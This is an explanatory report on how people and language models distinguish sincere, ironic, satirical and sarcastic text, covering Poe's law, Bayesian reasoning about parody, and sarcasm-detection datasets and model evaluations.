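# How well language models judge whether a source is sincere, ironic or satirical

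## What it takes to tell whether a speaker means it

Large language models learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, search the web and act on what they find. Many of the people who wrote that text did not mean it literally. They were joking, mocking a politician, imitating a preacher or setting a trap for a careless editor. A reader who knows the author, the outlet and the occasion can usually tell with little effort whether the author meant it. A model often has to judge without this context, because a search tool or a user gives it a few paragraphs without the page they came from.

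Linguists study the problem as part of pragmatics, which deals with how people convey something other than the literal meaning of their words. Computer scientists have mostly treated it as a labelling task (sarcastic or not, satire or news) and scored programs on how often they pick the right label. Both groups use "context" to mean evidence outside the text, such as author, outlet, date, audience, earlier conversation or tone of voice.

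### Four questions about a claim

A surprising claim raises four questions that people easily confuse: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether the speaker wants the audience to believe it, and whether the source is generally reliable.

Whether a statement is true does not determine whether the speaker is lying. Under the traditional definition set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a speaker lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone they want to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his Fascist guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. Someone who says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction,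 and believes it, is not lying even if no weapons exist.

Five people could say "The museum is open today" on a day when it is closed, each for a different reason.

| What is going on | Believes it? | Wants it believed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Yes | Yes | A guide has misread the timetable |
| Lie | No | Yes | A host who knows better wants a guest out of the house |
| Verbal irony | No | No | A visitor remarks on it to a friend in front of the locked door |
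| Satire | No | No | A mock newspaper has the culture minister declare the museum open after selling its roof |
| Hoax | No | Yes, at least for a while | A prankster pins a forged notice to the gate to draw a queue |

A sincere speaker means the literal content and wants the audience to take it that way, so a sincere claim can still be false. An ironic speaker does not endorse the literal content and expects the hearer to notice. Sarcasm is irony with a target, usually a person or thing the speaker wants to criticise or mock. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, give the example of a diner who, after a bad main course at a restaurant a friend recommended, tells her companion "The food is really succulent!" She does not believe it, so she is not mistaken, and she does not want him to believe it, so she is not lying. An ironic speaker need not state the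 opposite of the truth. The diner could make the same point by asking whether her companion remembered to take the restaurant's business card.

A clash with the facts often helps a hearer notice irony, but Mazzarella and Pouscoulous argue that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a diner finds a friend's praise of the food absurd but knows that the friend loves the restaurant, the diner has no reason to hear the praise as ironic. In the studies Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, younger children treat ironic remarks as mistakes, and somewhat older ones treat them as lies. Children do not reliably tell irony from deception until about 13.

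Satire criticises something real through invented or exaggerated content that its author wants readers to recognise as invented. The standard example is Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, in which he recommends eating the children of the poor. Satirists often use parody, which is an exaggerated imitation of a person, group or style. Scholars disagree about what counts as satire. Declercq (2018), in *A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)*, defines it by its purpose, which is both to critique and to entertain. In his account, each aim supports the other and neither is merely a means. He rejects the more common view that satire has a cluster of typical features but no essential ones.

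His definition of satire does not require invented material. One of his main examples is a television segment in which the comedian John Oliver used real news footage to argue that FIFA, football's governing body, would take the profits of the 2014 World Cup in Brazil. Oliver meant that claim sincerely, so a reader who dismissed everything in the segment as satire would be wrong. The example is hard to fit into any test that allows only one label per text.

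A hoaxer, by contrast, needs to be believed. *Fake News or Truth?* (Rubin, Conroy and colleagues, 2016) describes satire as a kind of deception that deliberately includes cues that it is false, whereas people who make other fabrications try to pass them off as true. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal submitted an article full of deliberate nonsense to the cultural-studies journal *Social Text*, which published it. Sokal later revealed the hoax himself, but his experiment could work only if the editors first believed the article was sincere.

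Some cases do not fit the grid well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man without a girlfriend who answers a friend's question with "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend". The friend already suspects a secret romance, and the man hopes the answer will confirm that suspicion. His answer is ironic in form, but he intends it to deceive, as a lie would. In another of its examples, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex that week. She replies, truthfully, that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks, although she had a date with the ex the night before. She believes her answer and wants her boyfriend to believe it too, but she is using it to mislead him.

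Reliability, the last of the four questions, concerns a speaker's track record, so it can't be judged from a single sentence. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous split it into competence and honesty, and point out that an ironic speaker can have both while deliberately saying something false. The staff of a satirical newspaper, likewise, may know the facts and have no wish to fool anyone. A reader who takes them for careless or dishonest journalists will be right not to believe the headlines, but for the wrong reason, and will then mistakenly distrust the editor in a serious interview.

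### Poe's law and its reverse

In August 2005, members of the Christian discussion site christianforums.com were arguing about evolution. One told another, "Good thing you included the winky", because people might otherwise think the remark was serious. Nathan Poe replied with what he named Poe's Law. He wrote that someone will always mistake a parody of a creationist for the real thing unless it includes a winking smiley or some other blatant sign of humour. People have since applied the adage to extreme views of every kind.

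*Emily Post for Usenet* (Schwarz, 1983) was a guide to manners on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups with hundreds of machines and thousands of users of very different ages and interests. It advised against sarcasm because readers had no voice or body language to go by. It also warned that anyone who posted satire without a sideways smile should not be surprised when people took it seriously, however obvious the joke seemed to its author.

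Poe's law, as he worded it, means only that someone will mistake a parody for a sincere view, but people who invoke it often mean much more. The philosopher Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, separates three versions. The weakest is that parodies of religious extremism will regularly fool some readers, which is true of indirect speech in general. A stronger version is that for every parody page there is at least one sincere page that is just as extreme. The strongest is that, without an overt cue, nothing in a parody page's content can distinguish it from sincere extremism. Aikin examines what happens to a debate when the participants believe these claims, and does not argue that any of them is true.

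Aikin's examples are still useful. On Landover Baptist, a website that parodies American fundamentalism, a fictional pastor dismisses global warming because God will soon turn the whole planet into a fireball. A sincere Sunday-school site cites God's promise in Genesis 8:22 as evidence against global warming. Most of the letters that Landover's owners publish come from people who think they are rebuking real but bad Christians. Aikin notes that these letters probably exaggerate the confusion, because the owners have good reason to print the ones that keep the joke going. The site also links to a shop that sells atheist T-shirts, so a visitor who looks beyond the text can tell with one click that it is a parody.

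Even the targets of a parody can miss it. Some commenters on a popular atheist blog welcomed a rap video in which cartoon versions of Richard Dawkins and other well-known atheists boast about how clever they are. The video was an advertisement for *Expelled*, a film promoting intelligent design, and its makers were mocking people like the commenters. In 1702, Daniel Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a parody of Tory pamphlets that attacked Protestant Dissenters. Some readers thought it was sincere. The authorities arrested him for seditious libel, and after his release he published several more pamphlets explaining what he had meant.

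The reverse error is to take a sincere text for a joke. Forum users refer to accusing a poster of joking as "calling Poe". In one of Aikin's cases, a creationist posted a long and badly made defence of creationism on a forum for guitarists, and a critic called Poe's law, saying that nobody could be so foolish without trying. A poster accused in this way has to choose between seeming incompetent and seeming insincere, and has no argument to answer.

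In 2002, rumours spread on Usenet that the doctoral theses of Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, French twins who presented science programmes on television, were a hoax designed to embarrass peer reviewers. The brothers continued to defend the work as genuine. An internal report at the French national research centre later concluded that the theses had no scientific value. This finding about the physics doesn't show that the brothers were joking, because people can sincerely believe nonsense.

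A reader can make either error only if the author had a single intention, and some authors don't have one. Post-irony is a name for work that treats something absurd in earnest or leaves unclear whether it is serious, sometimes on purpose. Some people online exploit this ambiguity by stating a view they hold and calling it a joke once they are criticized. Others only partly mean what they write and could not say which part they mean. Both "sincere" and "ironic" may be wrong for such a text, and more evidence would not make either label right. A probability of 0.5 does not really fit either, because it expresses doubt about which label is correct when neither is. An accurate answer would need a third label or a sentence of description.

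### The inference in numbers

Where the author did have one intention, the reader's problem has a standard mathematical form. Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

odds of parody after the evidence = odds of parody before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the author is parodying, divided by its probability if the author is sincere. Odds of a:b correspond to a probability of a/(a + b).

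Suppose a reader finds an unlabelled post in a place where one in five such posts is a parody. The prior odds of parody are 1:4, a probability of 0.20. The post is wildly exaggerated, and parodists exaggerate that much twice as often as sincere posters do, so the odds rise to 2:4, or 1:2, a probability of about 0.33. The reader then learns that the post came from a satirical website. If that is 50 times as likely for a parody as for a sincere post, the odds rise to 25:1, a probability of about 0.96.

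The steps can be added as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The prior contributes −1.39, the exaggeration 0.69 and the website 3.91, for a total of about 3.22. The website counts more than five times as much as the exaggeration. Adding the steps this way assumes that the two clues are independent once the author's intent is fixed. If parodists on that site exaggerate more than parodists elsewhere, the clues are not independent and the second ratio needs adjusting.

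In the strongest of Aikin's versions of Poe's law, the text's own likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the answer depends on the prior and the context. If sincere posters exaggerated as often as parodists, the probability for the post in the example would stay at 0.20 until the reader learned where it came from, then rise to about 0.93. Aikin's middle version does not by itself imply a ratio near 1. A single sincere page as extreme as the parody shows that content cannot give certainty, but the content is still strong evidence if parodists write that way fifty times as often as believers.

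People seem to weigh these things in a broadly similar way. In experiments that Mazzarella and Pouscoulous review, participants heard more sarcasm in a statement when its speaker was, for instance, a comedian than when the speaker was an English professor. The speaker's occupation also mattered more when the story around the statement leaned neither way. (Fuller models have the listener infer the speaker's sincerity and meaning together.)

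The likelihood ratios in the example are made up, and in practice the prior may be as hard to estimate as the ratios. A church newsletter and a comedy forum need different priors. A test set in which half the items are sarcastic has prior odds of 1:1, which few real settings share. Its builders must also choose whether an item's author or an observer decides if it is sarcastic.

### What a forced yes or no hides

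If the probability that a post is a parody is 0.33, a reader who must answer yes or no should answer no, and will be right two times in three. A reader with no doubt that the author was sincere would give the same answer, so nobody who sees only the answers could tell the two readers apart. A program that answered no for every such post would score 67% and miss every parody.

The Brier score does separate them. It is the squared difference between the probability that the reader states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the post is a parody and 0 if it is not. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and the reader states q, the expected score is

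p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the uncertainty that no reader could avoid on this evidence, and (q − p)² is the penalty for stating a probability q that differs from p. With p at one third, stating 0.33 gives an expected score of 0.22, stating 0 gives 0.33 and stating 1 gives 0.67. Once the reader knows about the satirical website, a flat yes carries almost no penalty, with an expected score of 0.038 against 0.037 for stating p. Forcing a yes or no therefore does harm mainly when the evidence is thin. Letting the reader abstain when the evidence does not settle the question makes the doubt visible, but does not show which way the evidence leans.

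Spitale and Germani (2026) object to binary verdicts on misinformation for related reasons in *FakeSpotter*. Their tool uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, to score a text on 19 features, and a statistical formula turns the scores into a graded risk estimate. On texts held back for testing, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.147 for short texts and 0.163 for long ones. Always answering 0.5 would give 0.25. The tool also made more errors on texts it had placed in its two middle, "uncertain" bands, as it should if those bands reflect real uncertainty.

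One of the 19 features is irony. A high irony score raises a separate caution index, which signals that the user should interpret the result with care, but it doesn't change the risk estimate. This seems sensible but limited, because the model sees only the text. Spitale and Germani withhold the source on purpose, because earlier work found that models' judgements of a text become biased when they are told who wrote it. But withholding the source removes important evidence for telling parody from sincerity, and in the worked example it was the main evidence.

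### Instructions, judgement and use

Unlike an ordinary reader of a post, a model is given a prompt. The prompt's wording can push the model towards a particular answer, or a particular way of using the source, regardless of the evidence. This instruction pressure comes in three kinds, and a response that suits one kind is wrong for another.

A user may tell the model to distrust a website and ignore anything from it. The model can comply by leaving the website's claims out of its answer, but the instruction gives it no reason to change its view of whether the writers were joking.

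A user may instead suggest an answer, as in "This is obviously satire, isn't it?" The hint deserves as much weight as the user's knowledge can support. If the user has read the site's "about" page, the hint has a likelihood ratio far above 1. If the user is guessing from the same two paragraphs the model has, the ratio is near 1, and a model that raises its estimate from 0.33 to 0.96 is just deferring to the user. Often the model cannot tell which case applies. Some change in its estimate is then reasonable, but a complete reversal is hard to defend.

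A user may also tell the model to report or accept a source, with instructions such as "summarise this article" or "answer from the document below and nothing else". The standard is then faithfulness, which means reporting what the source's author wrote or saying where the report departs from it. A faithful summary of a satirical article includes the absurd parts, and the model can add that the article looks like satire. Accepting the content as true for the sake of the task goes further. This is harmless when the question is about the plot of a novel, but much less so when the answer is passed on as fact to someone who never saw the instruction.

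An experiment can therefore measure both whether a model judges the author to be sincere, and how confidently, and what it does with the author's claims: repeat them as fact, attribute them to the author or leave them out. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous make a similar distinction for people, between interpreting an utterance and accepting it. The friend who recommended the restaurant can hear the irony in "The food was really succulent!" and still think that the food is good. With models, a mismatch between judgement and use can do more harm. One model may call an article satire when a user asks about it, then repeat its invented statistic when the next user asks about the statistic. Another may take the same article for a sincere report and omit the statistic only because the prompt banned the website. A test that checked only the final answer would fail the first model and pass the second,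 although only the first recognised the satire.

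## Sarcastic remarks judged by their authors and by observers

A program's score on a sarcasm dataset measures only how well its answers match the dataset's labels. An intended label records whether the author said the remark was sarcastic, while a perceived label records an observer's judgement. Most datasets rely on observers, who sometimes misjudge what the author meant.

### Where the labels come from

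The easiest sarcasm labels to collect are the tags that some people add to their own jokes, such as #sarcasm on Twitter or a closing "/s" on Reddit. A researcher can collect tagged posts, remove the tags and test whether a program can tell these posts from untagged ones. The tag comes from the author, but probably from one who thought somebody might miss the joke. Untagged sarcasm is labelled "not sarcastic". In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) describe tagged data as easy to gather in bulk but noisy.

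Labels from outside annotators show how a remark strikes a reader, and how often the annotators agree varies a lot with the material. Nine annotators judged each of the 9,386 posts from online debate sites in Sarcasm Corpus V2. The published agreement figure, about 80%, covers only part of the data. For MUStARD, a set of 690 scenes from television comedies such as *Friends*, two annotators watched each scene, and a third person settled disputes. The two annotators' agreement, calculated over most of the scenes, was only 0.23 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

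Labels also depend on how many annotators must call a remark sarcastic. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) discusses an earlier project that required two, so its "not sarcastic" posts included some that one annotator had found sarcastic. A single vote can occur because the annotator was careless, because only that annotator recognized the sarcasm, or because the post is ambiguous, and the final label is the same in each case.

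SemEval-2018 Task 3, a public competition on detecting irony in English tweets, combined authors' labels with outside annotation. In 2020 Silviu Oprea and Walid Magdy released iSarcasm, a dataset of tweets labeled by the people who wrote them. For its 2022 successor, iSarcasmEval, Twitter users submitted their own sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts and explained why the sarcastic ones were sarcastic. iSarcasmEval has 3,801 posts, 1,067 of them sarcastic.

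The F-score of earlier leading detectors, which had learned from observers' labels, fell from 0.75 to 0.33 when they were tested on authors' labels. An F-score combines precision (the share of flagged remarks that really are sarcastic) with recall (the share of sarcastic remarks that the detector flags). Many papers use the macro F-score, which averages the F-scores for the sarcastic and the non-sarcastic items. If a test has equal numbers of both, random guessing gets a macro F-score of about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time gets 0.33.

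Authors' labels can also be wrong, because an author can misremember or can decide after a hostile reception that a post was a joke all along. But if the question is whether the writer meant it, the author's label is still more relevant, because an observer has to guess what the writer intended.

### How well people do with text alone

People read sarcasm from text fairly well, though not as well as they expect. For *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues asked pairs of students to e-mail each other messages that were, for instance, sarcastic, serious, angry or sad, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2006). Each sender then guessed how well the receiver had understood the emotion in each message.

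Senders were reliably overconfident. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Sarcasm In The Digital Age* (2012), Kruger and colleagues report that accuracy was still 84% and warn against concluding that people are poor at communicating sarcasm by e-mail. Their example is the message "Blues Brothers, 2000—now that's a sequel". The sender knows it is sarcastic and doesn't notice how much depends on the stress on "that's", which the receiver cannot hear. The British Psychological Society describes another of the studies, in which people who had watched a joke performed before e-mailing it were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it.

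According to Thoughtcrumbs' *Emoticons in JPSP ;)* (2006), voice conveyed tone better than e-mail did, but friends judged tone no better than strangers, which is a little surprising because friends have more context. In three later studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, people were very bad at judging the emotional tone of e-mails from friends and strangers. Emotional tone is broader than sarcasm, which may partly explain why the later results were more pessimistic.

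Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, built a collection of comments and asked annotators to judge whether they were ironic. The annotators frequently needed more than the comment itself, such as information about the speaker or the topic. Machine-learning classifiers tended to misclassify the same comments, so some of their errors are probably due to missing context rather than misreading.

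On Reddit posts, a panel of five people averaged 83% accuracy, close to the e-mail figure. Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) presents this alongside its own researchers' finding that the model behind ChatGPT, without extra training, identified about 70% of the sarcastic comments. The two figures are different measures, since the 70% is recall, and a program could reach 100% recall by calling every post sarcastic.

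### Remarks with both kinds of label

To compare intended and perceived sarcasm directly, Jang and Frassinelli built the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, which has both labels for the same remarks. They wrote short situations involving a man called Steve, who behaves in a silly or annoying way in half of the first 32. Sixty native English speakers imagined being Steve's close friend and typed what they would say to him. In one situation, he gives you a watering can for your birthday, smiling strangely, although you don't own any plants. One participant answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

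The writers rated their own replies for sarcasm from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). They did this only after they had answered every situation, so the rating task could not prompt them to be sarcastic. Six other people then rated each writer's replies on the same scale. A second round used 40 new situations, 128 new writers and four observers per writer. For half of these situations, the writers imagined being Steve's colleague. The two rounds produced about 7,000 replies. Writers and observers also rated how annoyed the writer had felt.

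With the scale split at its midpoint, writers rated 31% of the replies as sarcastic and observers rated 34%. Both rates are well above the 8–12% that earlier studies found in ordinary use, as expected given Steve's presence. Writers and observers may have picked different replies despite the similar totals.

Jang and Frassinelli (2025), in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm*, used the corpus to study failed sarcasm, which they define as a discrepancy between what speakers and observers perceive as sarcasm. Observers may miss sarcasm that was intended or see it where none was. In one situation, Steve hears that the writer has a date and asks about the plan. The writer replied "We're going for Malaysian and then a gig" and rated the reply 6 (completely sarcastic), but the observer rated it 1. In another, Steve has spent half a year in Japan and brings up Japanese customs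 at every meal. A writer replied "That's cool to hear!" and meant it, rating it 1, but the observer rated it 6.

Between these extremes, Jang and Frassinelli measure how closely the observers matched the writer:

alignment = 1 − (average gap between the writer's rating and each observer's rating) / 6

Suppose a writer gives a reply a 4. If six observers give it 5, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 1, their average gap from the writer's rating is 0.83 and the alignment is 0.86. If they give it 5, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 3, the average gap is 1.17 and the alignment is 0.81. The observers' average rating is 3.83 in both cases, so a dataset that kept only the average would treat the two replies alike, even though one observer missed what the other five saw in the first case and the ratings ranged from 2 to 6 in the second.

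Two factors predicted alignment. The first was whether the ratings of the writer's annoyance and sarcasm fell in the same half of the scale. Jang and Frassinelli call such replies congruous. The reply about the Malaysian restaurant was incongruous because its writer was completely sarcastic but hardly annoyed (2). In a regression that allowed for differences between writers and situations, congruous replies had higher alignment (coefficient 0.15).

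The second factor was whether observers judged the annoyance correctly. Correct judgments were associated with closer agreement about sarcasm for congruous replies (interaction coefficient 0.42), but not for incongruous ones.

The interaction may partly reflect how observers use the rating scales. If they tend to give annoyance and sarcasm similar ratings, an observer who matches the writer's rating on one will also match on the other only if the writer is congruous. The finding still suggests that observers treat signs of annoyance as signs of sarcasm, and so miss cheerful sarcasm and suspect sarcasm from irritated people who mean what they say.

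### How models did on the same remarks

Jang and Frassinelli tested two kinds of language model on these replies. The first kind, BERT and RoBERTa, date from the late 2010s. They classify text but do not write it, and they needed training on part of the corpus. The second kind were small generative models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. These were given only a description of the situation, the reply, and an instruction to say whether the reply was sarcastic.

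All of the models did worse on incongruous replies than on congruous ones. Llama 3.1-8B, the best of the generative models, dropped from an F-score of 0.70 to 0.56 against the writers' labels. Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 0.64 to 0.52, and the larger Qwen2.5-7B did worse, dropping from 0.59 to 0.36. In a balanced test, a program that gave nearly the same answer every time would score roughly 0.36.

On congruous replies, BERT matched observers' labels better than writers', scoring 0.77 and 0.72 respectively. The generative models matched writers' labels better. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 0.64 on writers' labels and 0.59 on observers'. On incongruous replies, the generative models' advantage on writers' labels largely disappeared.

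One of two explanations Jang and Frassinelli consider is that generative models may adopt the speaker's point of view by default. To test this, they invented an onlooker called Sarah and asked two of the models what she would say about each reply. The models' scores against observers' labels did not improve. Their explanations still focused on what the speaker was feeling or trying to convey, then attributed the resulting verdict to Sarah.

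This evidence is fairly weak. A sensible observer also thinks about what the speaker feels, so the explanations could come from a model that is only answering the question. BERT and RoBERTa also learned from labelled examples in the corpus, which could teach them observers' habits, while the generative models had no examples. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of model type from the effect of training.

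The other explanation is that observers' labels are noisier. Where observers disagreed, averaging their ratings produced a label that many of them would have rejected. Every model did worse on such replies. For one of the larger generative models, the F-score against observers' labels was 0.71 when observers mostly agreed and 0.53 when they did not. The drop was smaller against writers' labels, from 0.70 to 0.58. BERT's score dropped a lot against both. This explanation needs no assumption about whose perspective a model takes, and it fits the numbers at least as well.

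Telling the models how annoyed the writer had been gave mixed results. Scored against writers' labels, Qwen2.5-3B gained 0.12 on congruous replies and 0.14 on incongruous ones. Llama 3.1-8B gained 0.02 on congruous replies but lost 0.07 on incongruous ones, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.05 on the former but lost 0.05 on the latter. A model that takes annoyance as a sign of sarcasm would be expected to show such losses, since that sign is misleading on incongruous replies. Jang and Frassinelli call the experiment inconclusive. All four generative models are also very small by late-2026 standards, so their scores are little evidence of what the strongest models can do, but the disagreement between writers and observers doesn't depend on the model.

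### What happens with new material

A detector can do well on one dataset by learning the habits of the people in it. Jang and Frassinelli (2024) trained BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, DeBERTa, on one dataset at a time and tested each on the others. The datasets were Sarcasm Corpus V2, MUStARD, iSarcasmEval and their own corpus.

After training on Sarcasm Corpus V2, RoBERTa scored 0.80 on that dataset but only 0.39 to 0.54 on the others. Training on the Steve conversations gave lower scores on those conversations (0.66 to 0.72) but generally better scores on other datasets. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored only 0.41 to 0.44 on MUStARD and iSarcasmEval even after training on the same dataset, so they had learned little that could transfer, which makes their failures on other datasets less informative.

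The vocabulary of the remarks helps to explain the pattern, because a swear word, for example, can be decent evidence of sarcasm in a debate about gun control but very weak evidence at a friend's dinner table. Jang and Frassinelli compared the sarcastic items that BERT caught only after training on the same dataset with those it caught only after training on a different one. In the debate posts, the first group had more anger, swearing and online slang. In MUStARD, it had more words about family and achievement, perhaps because the characters of *The Big Bang Theory* talk about achievement so much. In the Steve conversations, it had more agreement words, such as "ok" and "yes", and more religious words, mainly from "oh my god".

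Adding the situation before the reply improved scores on the home dataset by only 0.01 to 0.03, although Wallace and colleagues found that people often need context. The researchers simply joined the two texts, and small models may not have learned to use the first to interpret the second. The added text also contained no history of the writer, which was part of what Wallace and colleagues' annotators lacked.

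Generated data makes the problem worse. Researchers increasingly test detectors on sarcastic remarks written by a language model, since these are easy to produce and come with labels. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) found in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* that models were near-perfect on these remarks but did no better than random guessing on sarcasm from real people. They attribute the gap to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test but is unrelated to the meaning.

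The feature they identify is low entropy, which means that the text is predictable word by word. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their writing is usually more predictable than people's and can contain regularities that a classifier detects. If those regularities differ between the sarcastic and sincere items in a generated test, a model can sort the items without understanding the sarcasm. When people write both kinds of items, the regularities disappear and the model no longer scores well.

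Mahato and colleagues conclude that the models exploited the statistical signature of generated text and were "semantically blind" to the cues that irony depends on. They combine three sorts of evidence. Entropy analysis can establish whether the signature exists, but not whether a model uses it, so they also examine the geometry of hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside the model. If texts group together by their signature and not by whether they are sarcastic, the model is probably tracking the signature. But a model can represent a feature without using it to answer, so the most important evidence comes from causal interventions, in which a researcher changes something and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

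The collapse to chance was found only in the models tested, and a stronger model might do better. The warning about generated tests applies more widely. People reading text alone get about 83–84% right, and observers of the same remark often disagree. If some remarks don't contain enough evidence to show what the author meant, no reader can be right about nearly all of them except by luck. A near-perfect score is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut or a test that left out the hard cases.

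### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting) helps with many kinds of problem. In *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps with sarcasm, which people often seem to grasp all at once. They compared several prompts on four datasets, including MUStARD and the SemEval-2018 tweets.

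One of their own prompts, the "chain of contradiction", has the model follow fixed steps: state the surface sentiment of the remark, work out what the author really means, and answer "sarcastic" if the two don't match. In the "graph of cues", the model picks one clue after another, such as punctuation or cultural background, until it is confident enough to answer. The "bagging of cues" prompt has the model judge the remark several times from random selections of clues and takes a majority vote. An existing method, "tree of thought", explores several lines of reasoning.

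| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Chain of thought | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Tree of thought | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Chain of contradiction | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Graph of cues | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Bagging of cues | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The scores are macro F-scores averaged over the four datasets. Open-ended reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 12 points and barely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both models scored slightly higher with prescribed steps than with the plain question. The chain of contradiction made no difference to the much smaller Llama model, which scored highest with voting over random sets of clues.

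Yao and colleagues take the smaller models' results as support for the idea that sarcasm is non-sequential, but admit that the comparison as a whole gives no clear answer. The best result for the small models came from a fourth method, "tensor of cues", which brought Llama 3-8B to 0.65. But this method also trains extra components on labelled examples, which the prompting methods do not, so its lead is poor evidence about step-by-step reasoning. A simpler reading of the table is that a prompt's effect depends on the model. *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from a different structured prompt, which has the model consider implied meanings and then reflect on discrepancies.

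These are 2024 models, and many newer ones produce a chain of thought without being prompted to, so the 12-point loss may not appear in them. *SarcasmBench*, an earlier ranking from 2024, is out of date for the same reason.

The errors may tell us more about newer models than the scores do. With all three of the new prompts in the table, the models called sincere remarks sarcastic more often than they missed sarcasm. Yao and colleagues found that the models reacted too strongly to negative information, exaggeration, rhetorical devices and harmful words. Sincere people use all of these too, so such clues should shift the odds only modestly, as with the exaggerated post in the earlier worked example. *CHARM* (2026) reports that language models without task-specific training over-predict sarcasm across the whole range of capability, so the weakness is not limited to small or old models.

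### Whether tone of voice helps

Tone of voice should provide evidence of sarcasm that text lacks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (*When Models Hear What They Expect*, 2026) tested this with 1,202 clips from English-language sitcoms and 2,705 from Chinese stand-up comedy, about half of them sarcastic. They used two of Alibaba's audio models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, and later Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Software first reduced the background noise and audience laughter, which could have indicated sarcasm.

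The models judged each remark from the transcript, from the recording, or from both. In another condition, a filter removed sound above 300 hertz, leaving the melody and rhythm of the voice but almost none of the words. The filter raised the character error rate of speech-recognition software on the English clips from 9% to 91%, which confirmed that the words were mostly gone. With the filtered sound and no transcript, the Qwen models could not reliably detect sarcasm.

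Qwen3-Omni was much more likely to call a remark sarcastic when it was given the full recording as well as the transcript. In English, false alarms rose by 9.8% of all clips and missed sarcasm fell by 7.5%. In Chinese, false alarms rose by 8.6% and misses fell by 9.7%. These figures, from the body of the paper, show that Qwen3-Omni detected more true sarcasm with audio, although the abstract states that audio did not improve this. In English, the model made more errors in total than it did with the transcript alone.

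Its average F-score still rose, by 2.7 points in English and 5.3 in Chinese. The F-score for sarcasm doesn't count correctly recognised sincere remarks, so it can rise even when total errors increase. An earlier comparison, *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Understanding* (2025), found that audio was the best single input and that text with audio was better than either alone. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding, since the overall score can improve while the false-alarm rate gets worse.

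The false alarms would matter more in settings where most remarks are sincere. About half the English clips were sincere, so an increase in false alarms equal to 9.8% of all clips means that the model wrongly flagged roughly 20 percentage points more of the sincere ones. The fall in misses means that it caught about 15 percentage points more of the sarcastic ones. If those changes held in a conversation of 1,000 remarks, 100 of them sarcastic, the model with audio would catch about 15 more sarcastic remarks and wrongly flag about 176 more sincere ones.

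Chen and colleagues then asked what the models were reacting to. In the English clips, sarcastic speech tended to be lower in pitch, with louder peaks. In the Chinese clips, it was longer, with more total pausing and more rises and falls in pitch. The sincere clips that the models mistook for sarcasm had higher pitch and more frequent or irregular pauses than other sincere clips. In English, this higher pitch was the opposite of what marked real sarcasm. The models seem to have taken expressive speech in general for sarcasm.

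To test whether these features caused the errors, the researchers took sincere clips that the Qwen models had classified correctly, raised the pitch by about 9% and lengthened some of the pauses, without changing the words. The models then labelled 34% to 61% of the English clips sarcastic, depending on the model and condition, and 19% to 41% of the Chinese ones. Making the opposite changes to sincere clips that the models had mistaken for sarcastic corrected 30% to 56% of those errors.

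Qwen3-Omni's written reasoning suggests how this happens. For the sincere line "You had no relationship!!", the model described the voice as playful and exaggerated and the words as serious, and concluded from the mismatch that the speaker was being sarcastic. The chain of contradiction uses a similar rule, which also led to too many false alarms. People often say serious things in a lively voice, so a mismatch between words and tone is weaker evidence of sarcasm than the rule implies.

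Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the same bias in a milder form. Adding the recording to the English transcripts raised its false alarms by 13.2 percentage points, but the altered clips changed its answer in only 5% to 17% of cases. That rate rose by 21 points for English recordings without a transcript when Chen and colleagues based the alterations on Gemini's own mistakes instead of the Qwen models'. They checked the altered clips with automatic measures of intelligibility and sound quality. Ratings from human listeners would also be useful, because earlier experiments found that people, too, hear more sarcasm in a voice when its pitch and timing change, so some of the altered clips might have fooled them as well.

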